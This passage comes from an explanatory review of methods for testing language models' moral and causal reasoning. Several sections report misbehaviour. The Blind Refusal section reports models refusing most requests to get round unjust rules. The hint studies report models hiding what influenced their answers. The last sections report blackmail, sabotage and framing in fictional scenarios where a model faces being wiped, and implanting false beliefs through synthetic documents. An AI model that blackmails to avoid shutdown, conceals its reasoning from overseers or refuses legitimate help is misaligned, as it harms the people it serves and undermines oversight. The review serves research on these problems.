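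The neutral passages help separate the effect of emotion from the effect of extra text. In the clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so most of Llama's 30-point drop came from adding any passage at all. Gemma's shift looks emotional, because it was even larger (53 points) when measured against the neutral passages.

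*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* used the same 30 passages as part of its noise, and the models still listed much the same morally relevant features. The researchers converted the features into vectors that represent their meaning, then compared the lists made with and without the noise. For eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated stories. But the noise often changed how many features a model listed.

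Both studies could be right. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models, which had to answer many of the questions with a single letter, while the newer study used much larger models that could reason before answering. The studies also measured different things. If the reasons in a story are closely balanced, a bad smell might change the model's verdict without changing the reasons it lists.

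A similarity score can also hide an important omission, because it is an average over features. Suppose a model lists ten features of the tent story, and after the noise each has a match that scores 0.86. Now suppose the noise makes the model leave out the fumes, and the closest match left for that feature scores only 0.61. The average becomes

(9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835,

which would still count as stable.

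Larger models can have unstable verdicts too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* put nine leading models in charge of simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant with a growing chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to act now. The researchers wrote five wordings of each situation with the same facts and ran each one 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model made a given choice by up to 99 percentage points. That is the largest effect among many comparisons, and the researchers chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, where small changes matter most. Still, model size alone can't explain why the two distractor studies disagree. Collecting lists and verdicts from the same models on the same stories would show how much of the disagreement depends on the measure.

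### Requests to get round a rule

A model that ignores irrelevant details may also ignore relevant ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests this with 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most, the rule is unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, the people imposing it have no right to do so, or the user has a very good reason to be an exception. One example is a 1996 ban on six-foot satellite dishes, now applied to a laptop-sized dish in a place with no other internet service. The rest are controls, in which the rule is fair and the model should refuse.

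Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models helped with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about good ones. They responded to the difference but still refused most requests that the researchers thought deserved help. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the bad-rule requests and 33.5% of the good-rule requests. Five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the bad-rule requests, and letting the main model reason first made almost no difference (9.7%, against 9.9% without). Pattison and colleagues report that Claude and Gemini did best at telling the two kinds of rule apart, though no model helped often with bad rules and rarely with good ones.

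Marking by pair gives a different picture of Grok-4. Pick one bad rule and one good rule at random, and give credit only if the model helps with the first and refuses the second:

- Grok-4: 0.580 × 0.665 = 39%
- a model with the average rates: 0.246 × 0.958 = 24%
- GPT-5.4: at most 11%

Pattison and colleagues describe Grok-4 as permissive rather than discriminating, and another measure gives that description some support. Grok-4 was only 1.7 times as likely to help people evade a bad rule as a good one, while the average model was almost six times as likely. Pair marking treats helping people evade a good rule and refusing to help them evade a bad one as equally serious mistakes. Anyone who thinks the first does more damage should give the controls more weight.

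The good and bad rules appear in different stories, so these aren't minimal pairs. A closer comparison would keep the ban on satellite dishes and change only the size of the dish. Some refusals may also have been justified for a separate reason, because 57% of the bad-rule requests involved knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. But the models also refused about 60% of the remaining bad-rule requests.

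In more than half of the refusals about bad rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Two human reviewers thought the judge model was too quick to count answers as including this discussion, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, many models evidently detected the relevant fact and still refused. A test that only checked whether the answer mentioned the fact would have counted these models as sensitive to it.

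### Outcomes that get steadily better

Some facts come in degrees, and a model's preferences should change with the degree. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most desirable. To illustrate, a treatment might slightly ease a disease on a low step and cure it on a high one. Models chose between each step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per comparison.

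A model that prefers the cure to slight relief should also choose the cure over an unrelated option, such as a new public library, at least as often as it chooses slight relief over that option. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better step 97% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then measured how often each step beat each unrelated statement, which gave 3,000 series of seven win rates per model. The table shows the share of series that never fell from one step to the next and the share with a statistically clear trend.

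| Model | Reasoning | Never fell | Clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | On | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | Off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
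| GLM-4.5 Base (pre-training only) | Off | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the best models have incoherent preferences, and that reasoning helps more than model size. Reasoning raised the main score of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points but lowered GLM-4.5's. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, with or without reasoning.

The main score checks only that a series never falls, so a flat series passes. A model that chose the library every time, even over the cure, would pass with seven win rates of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score for never falling but the lowest share of clear trends, and its average win rates hardly changed from step to step. Part of its lead could come from not responding to the steps at all, although some flat series are reasonable, since even the top of a ladder may lose to something much better.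 The test is also so strict that one changed answer out of 20 can make a whole series fail. A score that left out flat series and allowed for dips that chance could explain would be more informative.

The scores also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 39% on those about personal freedom. Lazar suspects that preferences are more coherent on subjects close to those developers covered when training the model's character, and plans to test this. Alternatively, personal freedom may be harder to compare with other goods, in which case people's choices might be inconsistent too.

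### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 136 questions that most people find easy. Each question has three close variants that change names, order or layout, and sometimes the right answer. Eighteen models each answered all 544 questions six times.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues used the six runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen right answers in a row. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gaps between models were also wider. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on single answers (91.2% against 97.8%), but by 29 points on sixteen in a row.

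If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated, with a model often failing the same question repeatedly. But failing one version was a weak predictor of failing the other three. Among the top twelve models, in 61% to 85% of the groups with any mistake, the model failed exactly one version and got the others right every time, so a tester who asked only one of those others would have missed the failure. The model usually had the ability, but something about one version led it to the wrong answer.

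The standard is strict, and the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. People answered only the first version of each question, once, and got 90.8% right, so it's unclear how they would do on sixteen in a row. The exam also has little to do with causes and norms. Only two of the 136 groups are mainly about causes and hypothetical changes, no category covers moral questions, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

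But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle in which someone had changed the key condition. A model that objects to the father's sperm donation because it resembles incest may be making the same mistake. Pairs made from a well-known story and an altered copy are therefore especially useful, because a model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer to both. The glowing grill in the tent is a well-known warning, so the empty grill is the better test of whether a model is only repeating it.

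## What a model's explanation adds to its answer

Editing a scenario shows what an answer depends on, but it takes many questions, while asking the model for its reasons takes only one. If the model answers that Ana should have the grill taken out "because the coals give off carbon monoxide", the tester seems to learn both the answer and the reason for it.

But that "because" contains two claims. The first, that coals give off gas in the tent and the gas is a reason to act, is true. The second is that the gas led the model to its verdict, which can be false even if everything the model wrote about charcoal is true. The first claim answers the question of why the campers woke with headaches. But a tester who wants to know what the verdict on Ana depends on needs to know whether the second is true, and the "because" is evidence for it only if it fits the model's other answers.

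### Good explanations and faithful ones

A good explanation justifies the answer with true facts that support it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to name all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but not to report every internal step.

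A good explanation may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the digits and carrying. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The explanation justifies the answer 95 but leaves out part of how the model got there.

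An example in Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, can illustrate the reverse, a false explanation that is faithful to how the model answers. A model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. The explanation is false, since some birds can't. But if the model also answers that penguins can fly, the explanation was faithful, and the tester could use it to predict where the model would go wrong.

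### Predicting the next answer

The penguin question is a test of faithfulness that doesn't require looking inside the model. For the tent, it works like this:

1. Ask what Ana should do and why. Suppose the model answers that she should have the grill taken out, because burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide and the closed tent traps it.
2. Work out what this reason implies in other cases. Glowing coals in a tent made of fireproof cloth should get the same verdict, and an electric lamp should get the opposite one.
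3. Ask about those cases in fresh conversations, several times each. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that both answers and explanations can change from run to run, so a single mismatch proves little.
4. Compare the answers with the predictions.

The fireproof tent separates two reasons that support the same verdict in the original story. Someone worried about gas would still take the grill out, while someone worried only about fire might leave it. If the model's answer is to leave the grill, gas probably wasn't the reason for its first verdict. If the answer is that Ana should remove both the grill and the lamp, the verdict may reflect a rule against any device in a tent. Replacing charcoal with wood would be a weaker test, because most readers would predict the answer without the explanation.

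A wrong prediction can also come from a missing fact, for instance if the model doesn't know that burning wood gives off the gas too.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a variant that helps when the model declines to give a verdict. The tester supplies the fact that is missing according to the model's explanation, then asks again. For example, if the model writes that it can't advise Ana because the story doesn't specify whether the coals are hot, the tester adds that they are.

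### How well explanations predict

Chen and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then answered that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. On such yes-or-no questions, predictions based on the explanations were right 77% to 84% of the time. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (about 0.01) with how well it predicted the model's other answers. An answer key based on readers' approval would therefore not select for faithful explanations.

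Those percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict another model's answers with and without its explanation. If a₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

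the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations were most useful for predicting diagnoses of diabetes (43%) and least useful for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car (6%). In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle. Each model answered each case only once, so chance may have played a part, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

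Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were slightly more useful, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the other models' explanations scored 88% to 95% as high, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

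In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result. They looked for odd behaviour in response to ordinary requests and ran experiments to find its cause. Explanations from two Qwen models, as released, didn't help any of five other models predict which edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. In one case, a model with visible reasoning had to pick two shows from a list of 14, and *Phineas and Ferb* was always one of them. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

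The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues used standard questions with a few clearly labelled facts, where the obvious reason for an answer is often the real one. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that had surprised an observer, so an obvious reason was less likely to be right. Explanations are therefore probably least reliable when a model gets a strange case wrong, which is when a tester would find them most useful.

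A reason can also fit so many decisions that it doesn't help a reader predict which facts matter in a particular one. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), between 92% and 100% of the models' rationales appealed to weighing expected benefits and costs. Edits that should have changed the decision on that basis changed it in 59% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.8.

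### Influences that go unmentioned

An explanation can also be unfaithful by leaving something out. The best-known demonstration is by Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

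Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Later models were trained to reason at length before answering, and in 2025 Anthropic tested whether their reasoning mentioned more of what influenced their answers. It put a hint in the question, such as a statement that the answer is C, and looked at cases where the hint affected the model's answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

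Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, treating the reasoning and the final answer as separate texts. In 10,506 responses, the models gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
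| Neither | 11.8% |

Responses mentioned a professor's opinion in both the reasoning and the final answer in 58.8% of cases, the highest rate for any type of hint. When the hint came from leaked or stolen information, 62.7% of responses mentioned it only in the reasoning. A tester who reads only the final answer would miss the hint's influence in most of these cases.

The exact shares are uncertain. Young searched for keywords, including "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in long reasoning for other reasons. A model can also mention a professor's opinion and then reject it. Some models would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, so there was no influence to report. Young cites a companion study in which the method for detecting mentions changed the results by up to 30 percentage points.

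### Lofty reasons in every dilemma

A further problem with moral explanations is that models may have learned how a thoughtful answer sounds. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Judge models sorted the explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, social expectations and rules at the middle ones, and abstract principles at the highest.

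| Stage | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for a case of stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

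Their evidence supports the part about language. Developers train models on ratings that favour talk of rights, dignity and avoiding harm, and such talk also earns a high stage. But this training could shape the style of an explanation whether or not good reasoning lies behind it. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular for this reason. As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which they say scored lower because it had less moral training. But in their results it scored 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size.

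Kohlberg's scale may also be a poor fit for models. He meant it to describe how people change as they grow up, but a model learns from children's stories and philosophy books together, so there is no reason to expect it to pass through the same stages. Scoring at the same stage on every dilemma doesn't mean reasoning the same way about each one, either. A philosophy lecturer would probably score 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas and still reason differently about a lifeboat and a broken promise.

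Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices, because either choice in a dilemma can rest on reasons from any stage. Heinz might refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he believes everyone's rights deserve equal respect. A "low-stage choice" may therefore be consistent with a high-stage reason, which weakens the evidence for a mismatch between reasons and choices, the most worrying result if it held up.

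The prediction test doesn't use the scale. If a model answers that Heinz should steal the drug because a life matters more than property, the tester can change the drug to one that only eases a cold. The model's verdict should then change. If it doesn't, the verdict didn't depend on the value of life, however mature the explanation sounded.

### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered no.

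They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere.

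The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them.

The models made the fewest mistakes when recognising examples, but that task has the highest potemkin rate because the researchers doubled its error rate. Guessing gets half of the recognition questions right, so doubling makes a rate of 1 mean chance. The models got about 28% of these questions wrong, compared with 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

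A more serious weakness is that nobody measured how people do on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues present mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but students often memorise definitions they can't use. Peter, who knows the words for sexism but misses new cases of it, would fail in much the same way. The formal definition is also very strict, since a single mistake makes f differ from f*.

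In another of their experiments, which needs no human comparison, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in under 2%. These contradictions are real failures, but their frequency varied a lot between models even then, and all of these models are now old.

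### Marking an explanation

The verdict and the explanation need separate marks. Suppose three models all answer that Ana should have the grill taken out:

| Reason given | Supports the verdict? | Coals in a fireproof tent | Electric lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning coals give off carbon monoxide. | Yes | Take it out | Leave it |
| Burning coals give off carbon monoxide. | Yes | Take it out | Take it out |
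| Any device in a closed tent poisons people. | No, the rule is false | Take it out | Take it out |

The first model's reason is good and predicts its other answers. The second model's reason is just as good but doesn't predict its answer about the lamp. The third model's reason is bad but faithful, as far as these cases show. Marking only the verdict on the grill would give all three models the same score. Adding a rubric for the explanation would still not separate the first two.

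The tester marks an explanation by comparing it with the facts in the story and checking that those facts support the verdict. A judge model can do the second check without knowing the right answer. Chang and Geng (2026) used this method in *RAudit* to find cases where a model worked out the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one that the user had suggested. With GPT-4o as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed good at telling sound criticism from unsound, but the stronger GPT-5.2 found that Claude often gave in to pressure. Because the choice of judge can change the result, it is worth trying a second judge and having people mark a sample.

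Even a perfect judge of the text would pass the second model in the table, because nothing in its explanation is wrong. To grade an explanation's faithfulness, the tester should write down predictions based on it before asking about the new cases, and have someone else predict the answers without seeing it. The explanation should get credit only for the predictions it improves. If it mentions gas and the model still answers that the lamp should be removed, the tester should give credit for the knowledge about gas but not for basing the verdict on it.

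## Tests on models trained on known material

Even a faithful explanation doesn't show where a model got its reason, because testers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. They can address this by training a copy of a finished model on material they have chosen, then giving the original and the copy the same questions. If the copy can do something that the original can't, the new material is the likely cause.

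Suppose a tester invents a fuel called pellane, which is harmless while it burns but gives off a poisonous gas as it cools. The tester writes several thousand news stories, manuals and textbook pages about it, none of which mentions a tent, and trains the copy on them. The tester can then compare recitation, new answers and conduct:

- When does pellane give off gas?
- Some campers burn pellane on a hillside, wait until the fire is out and carry the warm stove into their tent. Why do they wake with headaches?
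- The model controls the vents in a mountain hut, and a guest asks it to shut them now that the pellane stove has gone out. What does it do?

In both cases the fire is out, so a copy that has only learned to link fire with gas will miss the cause of the headaches and shut the vents. The original model's answers show how well a model can do by guessing.

### The reversal curse

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a failure that ordinary questions tend to hide. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, they paired names and descriptions at random so that nothing in the models' earlier training could help. A model might read that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When the researchers gave it the description and left it to supply the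 name, it was no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

Training text often states facts about famous people in both directions, so a model can seem to have reversed a fact that it actually learned both ways. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the failure to reverse facts persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare even in that much text. They found that training on reversed copies of the text, with the words in each name kept in their original order, helped.

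The same thing could happen with causes. A model trained on text saying that pellane gives off gas as it cools may not name pellane when someone asks what could have poisoned the campers, so the tester should ask both from cause to effect and from effect to cause.

### Cakes at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. False claims are useful in these tests because the rest of the training data usually contradicts them, so an answer based on one probably comes from the new material.

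The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents set in a world where it was true. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages because without them the trained model brought up the fact in unrelated answers. They compared this method with stating the fact in a very persuasive prompt and with directly editing the model's internal numbers.

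Some of their questions were much like held-out scenarios. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A judge model then decided which temperature each answer fitted. Training on documents and prompting both led models to use most of the false facts in such answers, but direct editing didn't.

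The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling a model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the trained ones mostly kept it. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, having the model think for longer before answering made hardly any difference.

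The prompted models show why good answers about new cases aren't enough to establish that a model believes something. Someone who is asked to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F can work out what a bakery would then need, but will drop the pretence when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt whatever facts the prompt lists. This worked better than plain prompting, but the models still abandoned those facts in long arguments.

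Models' belief in claims that contradict basic science was fragile even after training on documents. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The model had therefore internalised the law in the sense of applying it but not in the sense of accepting it, two of the five senses of "internalised".

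Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Probes trained to separate true statements from false mostly classified the implanted facts as true. Stricter probes, trained to find implanted falsehoods, identified most of them but missed the most plausible. The researchers warn that a probe may detect the odd style of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

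One weakness is that the documents may have already covered some of the bakery questions, because they were based on descriptions that included possible implications of each fact. The 40,000 documents are known, so a tester can at least search them for this overlap. Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested isolated facts and no normative beliefs.

### CauGym's training questions

A tester can also teach a method instead of a fact. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, did this with CauGym, a collection of causal questions that a program writes in four steps:

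1. It draws a random causal graph with ten variables.
2. It names the variables, using real words with sensible links, real words with random links, or meaningless strings of four letters.
3. It gives each arrow a random strength and simulates the system to get the probabilities.
4. It fills in a template for one of seven tasks, such as finding the average effect of a treatment or the probability that the treatment was necessary for the outcome.

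Answers include a number to four decimal places, which makes guessing much harder than on a yes-or-no test like CLadder.

The researchers briefly trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 3,500 questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The best version scored 93.5% on CaLM, an older test whose construction method CauGym copies. The model scored 27.2% before this training, and OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4%.

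The gap between the trained model and o3 partly reflects CaLM's conventions. In an example that Chen and colleagues print, appearance is "high" with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether high congestion would have made high appearance more likely in cases where congestion was low. The answer should be no, but the answer key has yes because the program subtracts 0.0511 from 0.4358 and gets a positive number. If other questions from this template follow the same rule, a model that reasons correctly loses marks on them, while a trained model can learn the rule. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the trained model 90%.

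Results from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, support that suspicion. Its score rose from 57.0% to 65.2% when a language model rephrased the questions. In the congestion example, the rephrasing changed "more likely" to "reduced", which made the answer key correct.

Another sign is that the brief first stage of training raised the score on questions about the probability that a treatment was necessary from 1.4% to 78.8%. Such short training probably taught the model the expected form of the answer rather than causation.

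### Five test sets from one generator

Chen and colleagues made five variations on the CaLM questions and labelled two of them tests of internalisation. The column for reinforcement learning averages the results of two training methods, and the last column shows results for the same model trained only to imitate worked solutions.

| Test set | What is different | Reinforcement learning | Worked solutions |
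|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | Nothing | 93% | 70% |
| Rephrased | New wording | 86% | 62% |
| Omitted ("internalisation") | New wording, and no line naming the quantity to calculate | 90% | 40% |
| Deconfounding ("internalisation") | Every question requires adjusting for a confounder | 84% | 54% |
| Redundant | Two useless facts added | 90% | 66% |
| Insufficient | Two necessary facts removed, with "information missing" as a possible answer | 82% | 54% |

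The omitted set measures something that CaLM misses. A model trained only on questions with realistic names scored 89.1% on CaLM but 52.7% on the omitted set. Another version, trained without a reward for setting out its reasoning in a fixed format, scored 94.1% on CaLM and 65.1% on the omitted set. Chen and colleagues call that version's decline marginal, but on the omitted set it scored about 26 points below their best model.

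Still, a model can do well on both "internalisation" sets by recognising which of seven calculations to use, and the questions help it choose. In a printed example from the deconfounding set, talent influences both market demand and stress. The question gives the probability of low stress for each combination of talent and demand, and then the share of cases with low and high talent. These numbers suggest one calculation:

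- with low demand: 0.7671 × 0.6188 + 0.7114 × 0.3812 = 0.746
- with high demand: 0.8770 × 0.6188 + 0.8610 × 0.3812 = 0.871

A model that has learned to multiply each probability by the matching share gets the right effect, −0.125, without determining whether talent is a confounder. The redundant set should detect this shortcut, but the useless numbers in its printed example are for variables that play no part in the question. A harder version would add numbers for a variable that the model shouldn't adjust for, such as the heat of the machines in the workshop.

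Results on other researchers' tests show how far the training carried over:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CaLM | 27.2% | 93.5% |
| CLadder | 57.7% | 71.9% |
| CLEAR (questions about causal graphs) | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| CausalProbe-E (questions from news articles) | 80.3% | 80.5% |

The gain shrinks from 66 points to almost nothing as the questions become less like the training set, and surface patterns may account for some of the gain on CLadder. "Internalised" is a fair description within the range of this one generator, where the model handles new graphs, names and wording. But variations made from the same templates can't show that the model would spot a confounder in a news story.

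### Right conduct, with and without reasons

For norms, the most informative experiments come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 it found that models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email discovers that Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on various materials and measured how often they misbehaved in this kind of dilemma and two similar kinds, about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The models had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the published scenario couldn't have been in their pre-training data.

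The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct conduct in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

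Thousands of examples of good conduct therefore achieved little by themselves. In one of them, an AI system that assesses damaged ships declines to sabotage a rival, but it reasons almost entirely about the safety of the ships. In one of the better examples, an AI system whose performance is measured unfairly reasons that changing the data would be falsification and looks for a proper way to object.

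Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. They got the better examples by instructing the model that wrote them to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so those examples contained more norms as well as more reasoning about them.

Training on advice to users gave the more impressive result because it differs so much from the test. In the training examples, the model only advises a person who has to make a decision, while in the test the model itself has to act, using tools. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

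Knowing the training material also changes how to interpret equal scores. The model trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies and the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored about the same on the dilemmas, but only the model trained on advice faced an unfamiliar kind of situation. That model had the best overall score for misbehaviour in a broader automated audit.

### Reciting a constitution and following it

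Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays. They worried that models might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, so they measured how well the models recalled its contents, how they answered open-ended questions about their values, and whether they blackmailed Kyle.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the experimental models with better recall also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. They take this as a sign that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents that included stories about well-behaved AI systems cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, which wouldn't have happened if the models had merely stored the text.

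The correlation between recall and conduct is weaker evidence than it seems. The models had received different amounts of training, and more training could improve recall and conduct separately. The two would then rise together even if a model didn't use the constitution when deciding what to do about Kyle. This makes the amount of training a possible confounder, like the age of the machines in the workshop. The stories could also explain the correlation, since a model could learn good conduct from them without knowing what the constitution contains.

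A fairer comparison would use models all trained on the same number of tokens. Testers could also improve recall alone, by drilling a model on the constitution's wording and headings, and check whether its behavior changes. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning improved their models' recall without improving the open-ended answers.

They also found that, after the training, models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later commercial model. A model can learn Claude's values the way it learns any other character's, without using them when it answers for itself.

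The same separation appeared in behavior. In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI system a different name. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so this is a failure of invariance under the working definition. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

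### The same examples, different values

Comparing two models whose training differs in only one respect removes the confounding in the correlation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this with preferences about cheese. They took two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and trained each on synthetic documents about a different set of values. One copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of those preferences, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie.

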